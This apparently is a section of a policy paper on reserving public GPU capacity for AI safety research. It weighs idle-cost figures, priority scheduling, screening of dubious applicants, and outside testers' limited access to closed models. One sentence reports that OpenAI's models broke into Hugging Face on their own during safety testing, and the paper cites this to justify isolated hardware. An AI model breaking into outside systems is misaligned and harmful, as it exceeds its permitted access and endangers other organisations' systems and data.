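Critics of protected capacity point out that it may sit idle while other people queue. That is true of chips reserved so strictly that nobody else may use them. If safety researchers used 60 per cent of their 300 GPUs, the other 120 would sit idle for about 1.05 million GPU-hours a year, worth $2.1 million at $2 an hour.

Giving safety jobs priority avoids most of the waste, because other jobs can run on the chips until a safety job needs them. An interrupted job loses the work done since it last saved its progress, which averages half an hour if it saves every hour. If safety researchers reclaimed all 300 GPUs twice a week, the loss would be about 15,600 GPU-hours a year, less than 2 per cent of what the idle reservation wastes.

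Some safety tests do need separate machines. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during safety testing. An operator would not want a test like that to share servers and a network with hospital data. The operator could keep a few dozen separate GPUs for dangerous tests, accept that they will often be idle, and give other safety work priority on the shared machine.

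A second worry is that if safety jobs skip the queue, every applicant has a reason to call their work safety research. A start-up could present an ordinary product as a tool for trustworthy AI. Gan notes that telling safety research from research that makes models more capable is harder than telling training from inference, and that genuine safety research can also make models more capable. For instance, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

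A fixed limit protects the other users because, however loosely applicants use the label, they can't take more than 300 GPUs ahead of everybody else. The other users therefore lose at most the 409,000 GPU-hours already calculated for the high-demand year. But the limit doesn't protect genuine safety researchers from dubious applicants. If dubious projects ask for as much priority time as the genuine ones, and the operator can't tell them apart, the genuine ones get half of what they need.

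The operator therefore also has to screen applications, which is feasible at this scale. For the Alignment Project, AISI assessed every application for relevance and other criteria, shortlisted 101, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. A compute programme could use a similar panel. Davies and Vipra suggest that governments consider attaching conditions to public compute, and a requirement to publish results would discourage companies that only want cheap chips. Teams whose safety findings are too dangerous to publish could report to AISI instead. The operator should also publish a list of the projects that received priority, because outside researchers will recognise a doubtful project faster than an auditor would.

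### Access to closed models

The most serious objection is that many safety researchers need access to models more than they need chips. The most capable models are mostly closed, which means the company keeps the weights and outsiders can only send requests to its servers. Adding public GPUs doesn't give researchers access to these models.

Axios found several limits on outside testers that have little to do with public compute. Some testers had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. Testers often had to share one connection to the model, and the company capped the number of requests. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, said that companies give access voluntarily and that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that testing just before release is too late,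 because a model could do harm while the company is training it or using it internally.

A shared connection can run out of capacity when demand peaks, just as a cloud contract can. If five teams share a connection that accepts 200,000 requests a day, and each needs 400,000 to finish its tests, they need ten days in total. If the company releases the model after five, only half the tests will be complete. Even if the connection is almost unused for the rest of the year, that does not help, because all the teams need it in the same week. A planner should therefore ask how many requests the company guarantees just before a release, rather than how many it accepts in a year.

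Chips still matter for safety research. Hao and colleagues found that researchers used open-weight models most, and studying how a model works inside usually requires its weights. Findings about open models may not carry over to stronger closed ones, but researchers can at least check and repeat them without a company's permission. Testing also takes more compute than it used to. Testers told Axios that good security tests were becoming prohibitively expensive to build, partly because larger tests need so much computing.

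Governments can also bargain for access in ways universities can't. AISI tells job applicants that its staff have priority access to top models, and the Alignment Project can give researchers credits for commercial models as well as cloud computing. A public programme could count such credits as part of its capacity and negotiate higher request limits for its users in the weeks before a release. The European Union could do something similar through its AI factories. *The EU's (giga)factory strategy needs a Goldilocks approach* (2025), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that the factories "must include technical work on AI safety", and a safety programme there could combine chip time with negotiated access to closed models.

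The right mix depends on what safety researchers are trying to do, which an operator can find out by asking them. If a third of the approved safety work on the four-block cluster needs closed models, the operator could protect 200 GPUs instead of 300. The other 100 would cost about $1.75 million a year at $2 per GPU-hour, which is a reasonable first estimate of how much the ministry should spend on access to closed models.
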